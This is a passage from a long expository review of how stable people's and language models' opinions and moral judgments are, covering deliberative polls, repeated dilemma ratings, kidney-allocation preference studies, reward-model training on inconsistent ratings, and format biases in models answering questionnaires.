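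Most of the gap between the 2017 and 2022 results appeared even when respondents did not have to give reasons. But the comparison between the two years was not randomized, and the surveys used different samples and answer options. A general change in public opinion is unlikely to explain the gap, because the Sentience Institute, the research group behind the 2017 survey, found no significant trend in opposition to animal farming between 2017 and 2021. The definition and the arguments probably account for much of the gap, but nobody has tested their effects separately.

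A real vote shows how much the details of a proposal can matter. In November 2022, 48% of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, supported a ban on new slaughterhouses in the city. The campaigners objected only to having a slaughterhouse nearby.

### What the lower support means

The drop in support suggests that many of the people who agreed in 2017 had no prior opinion on a national ban, but their answers could still reflect related concerns. In the same survey, 70% of those with an opinion were uncomfortable with how the food industry uses animals, and 87% thought farmed animals feel pain much as humans do. Many people probably took the question to be about cruelty and based their answers on values they already held and a guess about the proposal. British respondents answered questions about invented bills in much the same way.

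The opponents' argument in the 2022 surveys, that the government could prevent cruelty without a ban, also gave these people another way to act on their values. A person could care about animals as much as before and now oppose the ban. Others may have agreed in 2017 out of habit or to express disapproval of the meat industry. We can't tell from the surveys how many people were in each group.

The lower figures do not measure prior opinion either. Someone who had never thought about a ban could construct an answer from the arguments on the screen, and different arguments might have produced a different result. Support might have been higher, for example, if the opponents had not mentioned a humane alternative. Some people may also have held a real opinion in favour of a ban and changed it when they read a good objection. To identify them, a survey would have to ask respondents beforehand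 whether they had thought about the subject, and then show the arguments to only a random half of them.

### Opinion after a weekend of discussion

Deliberative polls give people much more time and information. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed them in 1988 and has run many with Robert Luskin and others. Researchers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to an event that usually lasts a weekend. Participants receive balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups with a moderator, and question experts and politicians. The researchers then repeat the survey. Fishkin wants to know what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to consider the issue, rather than what it thinks now.

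The first British event, in Manchester in 1994, brought together about 300 people to discuss crime. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. This is mainly a belief about what works, so people could change it without changing their values. The change at America in One Room, a 2019 event in Dallas, was closer to a change in moral views. Before the event, 79% of participating Republicans wanted to make undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before they could apply to live and work legally in the United States, and afterwards 40% did.

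These before-and-after figures can't show how much the discussion contributed, because participants also read the briefing material, followed the news and knew they would be questioned again. Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin, Luskin and colleagues ran an experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, that isolated the effect of the event's discussions. Half the participants first discussed expanding the local airport, which was already a prominent local issue. The other half first discussed whether towns should share tax revenue, which had attracted little attention. Discussion changed opinions about the airport only slightly, but changed opinions about revenue sharing much more.

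In New Haven, discussion changed answers more on revenue sharing, which people had probably thought about less, than on the airport. This is easier to explain if many people arrived with an opinion about the airport and formed one about revenue sharing during the weekend than if discussion mainly uncovered opinions they already held. But the comparison covers only two issues, which also differed in other ways.

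An opinion someone forms in a discussion can still follow from values they already held. After a weekend of hearing about droughts, fisheries and court costs, Daniel might conclude that his principle supports legal rights for some rivers but not all. He would not have held that view when he arrived, but it would be a prior opinion if someone interviewed him a month later.

Group pressure could also produce new opinions. Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls and found that small groups did not routinely converge on a single view, become more extreme or move towards the views of their more privileged members. This makes group pressure a less likely explanation for the changes, but they could still result from the briefing material and experts, which are the same for everyone at an event. A stronger test would give random halves of the participants different briefing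 material, with each version written by people from both sides. If both halves reached similar conclusions about slaughterhouses, those conclusions would probably reflect values participants already held. If the halves disagreed, the choice of material would have influenced the result, much as question wording does in an ordinary survey.

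## Repeated moral judgments and the AI systems built on them

People's moral judgments change from one week to the next even when no argument or discussion has given them a reason to change their minds. Researchers who show someone two versions of a dilemma need to know how often this happens before they attribute a difference in answers to the wording. Engineers who collect moral judgments to guide a machine also need to know, because they usually ask each person only once.

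### Judging the same dilemmas three times

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to judge six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, as in the trolley cases, someone could save five people by causing the death of one. The answers ran from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with "Neither" in the middle. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, so question order can't explain changes in their answers. The researchers gave the characters new names to make the stories harder to recognise, and left out people who failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions.

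People changed 49% of their ratings, by an average of about two points. In 14% of cases (8% to 20%, depending on the dilemma), they moved from one side of the scale to the other. Another 6% moved to "Neither" and 5% moved away from it. The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66. A psychologist who used one of these dilemmas to sort people by whether they would sacrifice one person for five would therefore put about one in seven in the opposite group a week later.

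Under Converse's model, 14% changing sides would mean that 28% were answering at random. If the same 28% had answered at random on every dilemma, about 72% of participants would never have changed sides, but only 46% never did. If everyone had a 14% chance of changing sides on each dilemma, about 40% (0.86⁶) would never have changed, which is much closer to 46%. Many people were steady on most of the dilemmas and wavered on one or two, so the changes did not come mainly from a fixed group of people with no opinions on the whole subject.

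Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested several explanations and found little support for them. Answers to the dilemmas were not unusually unstable compared with other moral measures, even though setting one moral concern against another, as these dilemmas do, might make answers less stable. Two studies of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how far they agree with general statements about matters such as harm, fairness and loyalty, found correlations between 0.46 and 0.82 when people took it again. An interview about moral reasoning had a correlation of 0.44. The comparison is loose because some of the other studies waited longer before asking again, and because questionnaire scores average several answers, so a single statement might well be less stable than a single dilemma.

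When a rating changed but stayed on the same side of the scale, it became more extreme only 45% of the time. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the changes, that people felt more confident the second time and gave more extreme ratings.

Philosophers would worry less if people had changed their minds for good reasons, after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. To check, the researchers held a third session and analysed the 241 people, of the 262 who completed it, who passed the attention check. Only 16% said they had changed their mind about a dilemma in this way, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Tests of open-mindedness and reflective thinking only weakly predicted who changed.

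A change made for a good reason should also last, but people who had changed sides on a dilemma between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of changing sides on it again. If 14% of all judgments again changed sides in the third session, this would mean that roughly 35% of the earlier changers went back, compared with about 10% of everyone else. People who answered by tossing a coin would go back half the time, so some of the changes may have lasted, and the fivefold odds are weaker evidence than they sound. The calculation is rough, because the researchers' figure also allows for differences between people and between dilemmas.

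The researchers did not measure passing influences such as mood and tiredness, so the study cannot rule them out. They also accept that people might be more consistent when facing a real decision than when rating an imaginary one.

### From adolescence to adulthood

By surveying the same people over several years, researchers can see whether answers settle somewhere new or return to where they were. Kiley (2021), in *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, compared these possibilities in an American panel survey, then estimated how many people hold steady, change for good or waver on 544 questions from ten panels. Some people hold steady on any issue. Kiley concluded that attitudes are stable on average over the long term, but that the average often hides a great deal of short-term instability.

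Part of the research examined moral and religious beliefs in the National Study of Youth and Religion, which began interviewing 3,370 American adolescents aged 13 to 17 in 2002 and interviewed them up to three more times, the last when they were between 20 and 32. Kiley theorizes that people absorb conflicting ideas from the culture around them, and that their general outlook affects where the conflicts lie. For instance, someone with a traditional Christian outlook may always give the same answers about God and divorce, but waver on whether men should make most of the decisions in a relationship, because their church and the wider society disagree. Someone else may be firm on that question but waver on divorce, because they have absorbed both romantic and practical ideas about marriage.

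To test this, Kiley sorted the young people into groups with similar patterns of religious, moral and family beliefs. If a group was nearly unanimous on a question, its members should give steady answers to it later. If the group was divided, each member should be more likely to waver. The second prediction could easily have failed, because a divided group might consist of people with firm views on both sides. Kiley found that people's patterns of belief somewhat predicted both who gave steady answers and who wavered.

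This suggests that wavering depends partly on a person's other beliefs, not only on the question or how carefully they answer. But more than a third of the original sample did not take part in the last round, and those who stayed may have had more settled views. Most adolescents also hear about these subjects at home, at school or in church, so many of the respondents probably had an opinion before the first interview.

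### Choosing who gets a kidney

Computer programs already help arrange kidney exchanges, and some researchers want such programs to reflect people's moral views. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order each time.

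In the larger of the two experiments, the 52 people analysed chose between patients described by the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependants, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight. On three of the repeated pairs, nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and individuals made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the three pairs that divided opinion, individuals made their usual choice 86% to 88% of the time. Answers were somewhat steadier in the smaller experiment, which had 19 people. The paper's abstract gives a rate of change of 10% to 18% on controversial pairs, which is higher than most of the paper's detailed results.

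Two answers from the same person would differ more often than the 12% to 14% rate of unusual choices, because either answer could be the unusual one. Allowing for how much people varied, the results imply that a person asked twice about a divisive pair would give different answers about 17% to 20% of the time. That is close to the 23.0% in Jenke and King's surveys.

General carelessness is unlikely to explain the inconsistent answers, because people were almost perfectly consistent on the easy pairs. Haste does not seem to explain them either, because people spent longer on the answers that departed from their usual choice. On one pair, for example, those answers took 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice.

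Boerstler and colleagues found better evidence that people waver on close calls. They used a standard statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient a score and turns the difference between two scores, d, into a probability:

probability of choosing patient A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose Daniel gives a patient 0.1 points for each year of life gained and 0.5 points for each dependant. Patient A would gain more years, but patient B has two more dependants, which are worth 1 point.

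| Extra years for patient A | A's lead in points | Chance that Daniel chooses A | Chance of a different answer next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 40 | 3 | 95% | 9% |

Daniel's values are the same in every row, but his answers look random in the first row and like a firm opinion in the last. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's points from their choices. On the divisive pairs, participants gave more stable answers when their own scores for the two patients were further apart (correlation 0.43). As with Jenke and King's invented candidates, participants constructed every answer, but most apparently drew on fairly consistent priorities.

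### Telling noise from changed priorities

Someone's priorities may also change during a study, and an engineer would want to follow a considered change but ignore a lapse of attention. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in a larger kidney study. They analysed the answers of 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions and passed the attention checks. The patients in each pair differed in up to eight ways, including past violent crimes and how much they used to drink. People changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

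To look behind the answers, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session. They then measured how often a person's models agreed about new pairs of patients, beyond what chance would produce. Splitting people at the middle of the range on both measures gave four groups:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | What the models suggest |
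|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | They relied on few details, and on fewer over time |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | They began with more details and also narrowed them down |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | They went on using many details |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | They used many details and kept changing how much each one mattered |

People who narrowed their attention to a few details may have learned what mattered most to them, or they may have got tired. Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone can't show which, and recommend also asking people for their reasons. That would help, although participants in the Swedish park study gave fluent reasons for answers that researchers had secretly reversed.

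It is also hard to tell whether the last group really changed its priorities. A model fitted to 60 choices is imprecise, so two sessions can produce different models even if the person has not changed. Boerstler and colleagues measured this with an invented participant who always followed one fixed rule. Simple models fitted to different sessions of this participant's choices still gave different predictions for 11% of new pairs, compared with 17% for real people. Most of the apparent change could therefore have come from the fitting, although a different rule might have given a different figure. Random answers would also make the models differ more without any change in priorities.

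Keswani and colleagues' evidence that the last group's priorities kept changing has a similar problem. Their measure adds up the changes between consecutive sessions, so it can't fall, even when someone's priorities change and then change back.

Comparing sessions by how far apart they were is a better test. If people had fixed priorities and answered with some randomness, models from distant sessions would agree as often as models from neighbouring ones. Agreement fell slightly as the gap grew (a correlation of −0.12). In the last group, a model trained on one session also made more errors the further ahead it had to predict, and this pattern was clear in three of four tests. Some people's priorities, or their ways of getting through 60 choices, probably changed over time.

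Unsteady answers made people harder to predict. Neural networks trained on one person's choices were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least steady group than for the steadiest. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers trained on everyone's choices. Part of this error is unavoidable. If someone makes their usual choice 80% of the time, a model that correctly learns that leaning and always predicts it will still be wrong 20% of the time. Comparing the predictions with each person's usual choice on the repeated pairs would show how often a model had learned the wrong leaning.

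### How ratings train a language model

Language models are AI systems that produce text by assigning probabilities to what comes next. Developers use human judgments to influence their replies through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first compare two replies to the same request, or rate each one. The developers then train a second system, the reward model, to predict those judgments, giving higher scores to the replies people seem to prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce replies that score higher. The reward model can score millions of replies that no person has read, so any mistake in what it has learned affects those scores too.

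Many reward models use the same formula as the kidney studies, with replies in place of patients. If raters choose reply A over reply B 75% of the time, the formula puts A's reward about 1.1 points above B's, because 1 / (1 + e^(−1.1)) is 0.75. But several different groups of raters could produce that 75%:

- Three quarters always prefer A, and one quarter always prefer B.
- Everyone leans towards A and chooses it three times out of four.
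- Half always prefer A, and the other half toss a coin.

The reward is the same in each case, and training pushes the language model towards A. In the first group, this overrules the quarter of raters who really prefer B, while in the last group nobody prefers B.

Coin-tossing alone does limited harm, because it brings the two rewards closer together without reversing their order. A consistent habit does more harm. If Marta always chooses the longer reply without reading either, the reward model will learn to favour length, and adding more raters like her will strengthen that preference. As with her habit of agreeing, asking her twice would not reveal the problem.

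### Whether the ratings are preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers have worked hard on combining ratings but paid too little attention to whether the ratings express preferences at all. They grant that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, and that some training now relies on answers a computer can check. But human judgments remain central to safety training, where the questions are more often moral.

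The researchers examined two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored replies from AI systems, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. In one PRISM exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the system offered to help. One person saw this exchange three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

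These totals overstate how often people contradicted themselves. The user's message was identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, but the system's reply was identical in only 65. Where the replies differed, people may have liked one better than the other.

The PluriHarms ratings came from only seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues expected different ratings for four of these pairs because one request was plainly worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistent ratings differed in the expected direction, so those raters were doing what the task required.

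The other three pairs made the same request in different words, and in 17% of cases a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. For two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of people gave ratings that far apart, but the average ratings were 48 and 49, so these differences would hardly affect a reward model trained on many raters. For two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, changing the wording lowered the average from 80 to 65, and adding raters would not remove that difference. However, one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some raters may have had good reason to think the version about rapidly increasing a reactor's reactivity sounded more dangerous.

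### What the 57% and the 18.6% measure

Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 PRISM cases in which the message, the reply and the AI system were identical but the ratings were at least 15 points apart. They called 57% of these cases non-attitudes. This percentage doesn't estimate how common non-attitudes are among all ratings, because they selected only cases with inconsistent ratings. They acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent ratings.

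Ghafouri and colleagues also assigned the labels largely by content. If they could think of no plausible preference about an exchange, they took widely different ratings as a sign of a non-attitude. They gave that label to all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar remarks. They count this pattern in favour of their categories, but it mostly follows from how they defined the categories. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political values. They classified three of these as constructed preferences and one as a real but unsettled preference, so they found no non-attitudes on moral subjects, though the sample was very small.

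PluriHarms reports that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. It defines inconsistency differently from studies that use repeated ratings, by comparing the spread of a person's ratings across different requests on one theme, such as privacy, with the spread in random sets of that person's ratings.

Suppose Ruth rates five requests about privacy at 100 each, because she thinks any breach of privacy is very harmful. Daniel rates them 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100, because he thinks some are worse than others. Both would give the same ratings again next month. But Ruth's ratings on this theme have no spread, so she counts as perfectly consistent, while Daniel may count as inconsistent because he distinguishes between the requests. Comparing each person with their own overall spread does not solve this, because Ruth may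 use the whole scale on other themes.

Ruth's average harm rating is also higher than Daniel's. Ghafouri and colleagues found the same link across the dataset, where the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. They conclude that inconsistent raters are biased towards leniency. The consistent raters may instead have placed more requests at the top of the scale, where there is no room for their ratings to vary.

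The flipped verdicts came from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority's view. The detailed results list 17 flipped verdicts when only the more consistent half of the raters could vote and 11 when only the less consistent half could, but they don't show how the 18.6% was derived from these counts. Leaving out any half of the raters could change the result for requests that divide opinion almost evenly, so a fair comparison would also leave out a random half and count the flips.

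### Inattention, noise and repeated checks

Inattention would be a simpler explanation for the inconsistent ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently, and that it varied with wording and content. This makes general carelessness less likely, but it doesn't rule out satisficing. Someone who reads a dangerous request carefully may still see little point in deciding exactly how good a greeting is.

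Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different problems with ratings need different remedies. A developer should discard a non-attitude, rewrite a confusing question, and keep a weak preference but give it less weight. This is their answer to the possible objection that statisticians can already handle unreliable ratings with models that allow for differences between raters and between items. They add that ordinary noise models can't easily deal with errors that lean in one direction.

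The first part of this reply is stronger, because the three groups of raters who chose A 75% of the time would need different treatment. The second part relies heavily on a link between inconsistency and leniency that may be an effect of the scale. Sorting the ratings is also difficult in practice because, as Ghafouri and colleagues concede, a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical. They also concede that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent ratings produces a better reward model.

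They suggest that developers repeat 5% to 8% of each person's items, at least 20 items apart and preferably in another session, and let raters say they are unsure. In their example, 500 repeated ratings at 50 cents each would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. That is cheap enough to be worth doing, and it would provide a count of how often people give identical items the same rating, which the 44 cases lack. To catch habits like Marta's, developers would also have to vary the items, for example by showing her the same two replies again with the shorter one padded until it is longer than the other.

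## Questionnaires given to language models

Researchers also give fully trained language models questionnaires written for people. A model will usually choose an answer if the instructions require one, whether the subject is abortion or the rights of rivers. Researchers need evidence that the answer depends on something in the model, and not just on the questionnaire's layout, before they treat it as the model's opinion.

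### What a prior opinion could mean for a model

A language model's nearest equivalent to a prior opinion is a disposition, acquired in training, to favour one side of an issue. Researchers mostly look for this disposition in the model's answers. If the model has one, it should favour the same side when researchers reword a question without changing its meaning, or relabel or reorder the options.

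This definition doesn't require a model to believe anything in the way a person does. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) uses "belief" in a similar sense, in which a model has a belief if treating it as having one helps explain and predict its behaviour.

A model could favour legal rights for rivers under every wording because its training text contained many arguments for them. Its preference would then resemble Ruth's opinion. Another model might answer consistently even though its training text contained no such arguments, because training made it favour protecting anything that can't defend itself, as Daniel does. A third might choose option B whatever B stands for, a habit even less related to rivers than Marta's habit of agreeing. The first model is hard to tell from the second because researchers often don't know what the training text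 contained.

With language models, researchers can create an opinion and then test whether a questionnaire detects it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with survey questions on which most Democrats had given one answer and most Republicans another. They reworded each question in a subset 25 times, attached one party's answer to each rewording, and trained three models on these questions and answers. The models were small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The share of training answers from one party ranged from 0% to 100%.

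On the original versions of these questions, the models leaned further towards the better-represented party than the training answers did. Among the answers that matched either party, one model sided with the Democrats from 0% to 99% of the time, depending on the mix of parties in its training answers. The models also leaned the same way, but more weakly, on questions the training had not covered. They had something close to a prior opinion on the covered questions and behaved more like Daniel on the others. Because the lean extended to new questions, it is less likely that the models had only learned which option number to give, though reversing the options would test this more directly.

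Some of these dispositions were also hard to change. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of changing the models' answers. One intervention, called "override", which they applied when asking the question, flipped 58% of answers in models that had stayed neutral through two stages of training, but only 2% in models that leaned Republican after both stages.

A company may also give its model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. Someone who wants to know how a finished product will answer should count these instructions as part of its disposition, but someone studying the effects of training should leave them out or vary them to see which answers stay the same.

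### Why human tests do not transfer directly

Interviewing people a second time is informative partly because they may have forgotten their first answer. A model need not have any record of the first question, since researchers can start a new conversation each time, so a delay makes no difference unless the developer changes the model in the meantime. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) describes a test that repeats questions after three or four weeks. It points out that a model may answer an identical prompt the same way every time but answer differently when the story around the question changes.

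The delay can even mislead readers, because companies can update a model without renaming it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) includes a case study of a model whose behaviour changed while its official identifier stayed the same.

Researchers can reset a model and have it answer in both orders without remembering the first attempt, so they can see which of its answers depend on the order. A split-ballot experiment can't show this for an individual person, because each person answers in only one order.

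Response instability can also vary without any change in the model, because it depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly software picks from the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 90% and "disagree" 10%. At a temperature of 1, the software uses those probabilities, and two answers to the same question will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. At 0.5, it squares both probabilities and rescales them, which raises "agree" to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%, and the two answers differ only 2% of the time. At 0, it always picks "agree", apart from small technical variations.

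When a model puts nearly all the probability on one answer, a state called saturation, its repeated answers will agree at any ordinary temperature. This agreement could reflect a firm disposition or a habit of choosing a particular letter. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) had models repeatedly sort items in a test of values. Two Qwen3 models produced identical results every time, while GPT-5.1's sorts had a correlation of only 0.47, even at a temperature of 0. The paper warns that a model's results can be highly repeatable even if its values aren't organized like people's.

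Models also answer in character when told to. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models one-sentence identities and a survey of 42 questions about human nature, morality and reality. "You are a philosopher" changed few answers, "You are a tax accountant" changed more, and adding that the accountant helped clients evade taxes changed the most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused that last role. A result from one role may therefore not hold in another, though such a shift doesn't show that the model had no disposition of its own.

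### Order, labels and layout

Early studies found that models' answers depended heavily on format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) examined the survey answers of 43 models. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models tended to choose whichever option was labelled A, even when the options were shuffled, and that their answers were close to random after correction for such biases. Röttger and colleagues (2024) showed that models' scores on a political test depended on the format of the prompt, such as whether it was a multiple-choice question. Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) tested models for response biases known from human surveys and found that wording also affected the answers. The models in these early studies are now several generations old.

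Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier ran a larger test in 2025 with questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's values and beliefs. According to Kang, they conducted 334,800 interviews with 18 models, changing the questions and answers in ten ways. Almost all the models tended to favour the last option. People do this mainly when they hear a list, so findings about people who read a questionnaire may not predict which options a model will favour.

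Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared factual questions with questions about values and politics. They used models from four families, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, at a temperature of 0. For each question, they measured the share of versions that produced the model's most common answer:

| What changed | Factual questions | Value questions |
|---|---|---|
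| Some words, replaced by near-synonyms | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| The wording of the instruction | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| The labels of the options | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| The layout | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| The order of the options | 0.49 | 0.33 |

Models were less consistent on value questions in every row, and the gap was smallest for changes of individual words. Consistency looks worst when the options were reordered, but those figures may be misleading. Kamal and colleagues explain how they matched answers when the labels changed, but not when the options were reordered. If they compared letters, a model that chose the same option every time would look inconsistent, because that option's letter would change. The low figure for factual questions is a reason to check this, since a model that can answer a question correctly should do so wherever the right option appears.

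Reversing a scale can also show whether a model follows the labels. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to six models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The questionnaire checks attention with one item that people should rate low and another that they should rate high. In a Norwegian sample, 92% of people passed this check. Three of the models failed it, though average scores from models that failed could still look close to human ones. Qwen3-8B had a 99% chance of passing when 1 was the low end of the scale but only a 30% chance when 1 was the high end, apparently because it responded to the digits more than to their meaning.

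Two of the models passed in both directions, but their moral profiles still changed when the scale was reversed. For one of them, Gemma 4, a measure of distance from the average Norwegian fell from 5.42 to 2.80. Telling Gemma 4 to answer as an ordinary Norwegian had a smaller effect, reducing its average distance across both scales from 3.65 to 2.05. Researchers using only one version of the scale could therefore have mistaken an effect of the numbering for a difference in values.

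### Yes to both questions, or no to both

Someone who says no to "Do you approve?" should generally say yes to "Do you oppose?" Huang tested whether ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do this, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Huang's measure of bias amounts to the chance of a yes to the first question plus the chance of a yes to the second, minus 1. The score is 0 if the answers are consistent, −1 if the model always says no to both questions, and +1 if it always says yes to both.

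A model's score can reflect a bias toward a word or toward a position in the list of answers. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when "yes" was listed first, saying no to almost everything. Huang's results imply a score of −0.49 when "no" was listed first. The average, −0.70, measures the bias toward the word "no", and half the difference, 0.21, measures the bias toward the last answer listed.

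Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with A and B, and varied which letter meant yes. Any remaining tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes can't come from the words or the letters:

| Model, with reasoning off | Yes–no score | Part due to the word | Part due to position | Tendency to affirm, with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.03 |
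| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The two Claude models' apparent rejections of both questions depended mostly on the word "no" and its place in the list. A neutral respondent could honestly say no to both, because they neither approve nor oppose, but a neutral model should also reject both when the answers are A and B, and these models did not. Huang notes, however, that both models gave fewer usable sets of answers than planned.

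GPT-5.6-Luna is more like Marta. It tended to affirm the proposal whether the question was about approving or opposing, even when Huang replaced A and B with other labels, such as numbers and symbols. A researcher who only reversed the yes–no question and the order of the options would have rated it among the least biased models.

The form of the question affected a model's answers most on dilemmas where the model was close to undecided, much as people wavered most when the choice between two kidney patients was close. A model can therefore look unbiased because the dilemmas are easy for it. Letting models reason in writing before answering reduced the largest biases, but it did not reduce every kind of bias in every model.

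Huang also found good evidence of dispositions behind these biases. Models rated the two courses of action in each dilemma on 24 versions of a scale that varied in range, direction and wording. The results differed from one another by only 0.10 to 0.21 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a separate test, models stated their decisions in their own words, and these decisions, as classified by other models, correlated at about 0.87 with the ratings. Chance or a preference for a particular letter would not easily produce that agreement. Most of the dilemmas are well known and may have appeared in the models' training data, but a disposition acquired that way would still have existed before the question was asked.

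### When balancing the options hides a habit

Researchers often deal with position effects by swapping the options in half of the trials and averaging the results. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show that this can make a habit of choosing the same position look like a balanced opinion. They tested nine models on 18 dilemmas, mostly about trade-offs between values, and presented each dilemma to each model 40 times. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 40 trials, 20 in each order, so it chose each value exactly half the time.

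Claude Opus 4.8 was at 100% in one order and 0% in the other, which averages to 50%. A model that was evenly split would also average 50%, but it would be near 50% in each order. Researchers can distinguish these cases by reporting the results for each order separately.

Won and colleagues counted a dilemma as locked if the model's most common letter was the same in both orders. A model answering at random would look locked on about 34% of dilemmas. Its 20 answers in each order have an 18% chance of splitting 10–10, which gives no most common letter. Both orders avoid a tie about 68% of the time, and the two letters then match half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on 61% of dilemmas and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all of them, both clearly above chance, while Claude Sonnet 5, at 50%, was not clearly above chance.

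These habits depended on how the researchers accessed the model. The 61% came from Anthropic's command-line program for subscribers. When they connected to Claude Opus 4.8 directly, it was locked on 39% of dilemmas, and letting it reason first reduced this to 22%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also fell to 22% with reasoning. The results show only that the earlier 50% averages were not evidence of neutrality. Won and colleagues don't claim that the answers given with reasoning are the models' true values.

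### Probabilities are not shares of opinion

Some researchers read the probabilities a model gives to "yes" and "no", instead of collecting its answers, and treat them like the percentages in a poll. Kang tried this in a pilot study of question order with one 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The study used 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from old opinion surveys. Kang put each possible answer to the first question into the conversation in turn, then measured the probabilities for the second question.

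In 17 of the 18 pairs, most of the measured answer probabilities were above 99% or below 1%. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent made little difference, since the same was true of seven of the eight pairs tested that way.

Labels also affected the results. Thirteen pairs labelled the original answer options A and B, and Kang swapped the letters to check their influence. For four pairs, this reversed the verdict on whether the answers satisfied the QQ equality. In another pair, the model said no to both questions in one order, but in the other order it said yes to both with a probability of 39%. That figure is an average over the two labellings, so it doesn't mean the same thing as 39% support in a poll. Kang's results imply that the probability was about 68% with one labelling and 9% with the other.

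Even without saturation, a model that agrees with a probability of 60% differs from a public in which 60% agree. If researchers interview 100 people twice, many of those who agreed the first time will agree again, because people differ from one another. If they run 100 fresh conversations with a model twice, a conversation's first answer doesn't help predict its second, because all the conversations start from the same model and prompt. The model behaves like 100 people who each toss the same weighted coin. Researchers can add variety by assigning different characters, as Jenke and King did, but their choice of characters then partly determines the result.

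Averages can also hide differences in how models distribute probability across the ratings. Andersen and Dichas scored each item by multiplying every rating from 1 to 6 by its probability and adding the results. A model that gave 1 and 6 a probability of 50% each would score 3.5, the same as a model that divided its probability equally between 3 and 4.

Kang does not claim that other models behave the same way. Armstrong later tested 22 models, including the one Kang used (*Written Once, Read Differently*, 2026). In each trial, the conversation showed the model as having already said yes or no to one question, such as whether chess is a sport. Armstrong then measured how much this changed its answer to another question about chess. In every model, removing one internal pattern that was shared across subjects eliminated at least 83% of the effect. Part of an earlier answer's influence may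 therefore come simply from the model having said yes or no, whatever the question was about.

Kang's model may be a poor guide to how question order affects models in general. In this study, strengthening the "yes" side of the pattern made that model less likely to answer yes to the second question for 96% of questions, compared with 14% to 49% for three other models trained to follow instructions. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found order effects in four other openly available models in an experiment on affordable housing. It found no clear effect in people, but did not test whether the models and people differed.

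### Prompting and sampling choices

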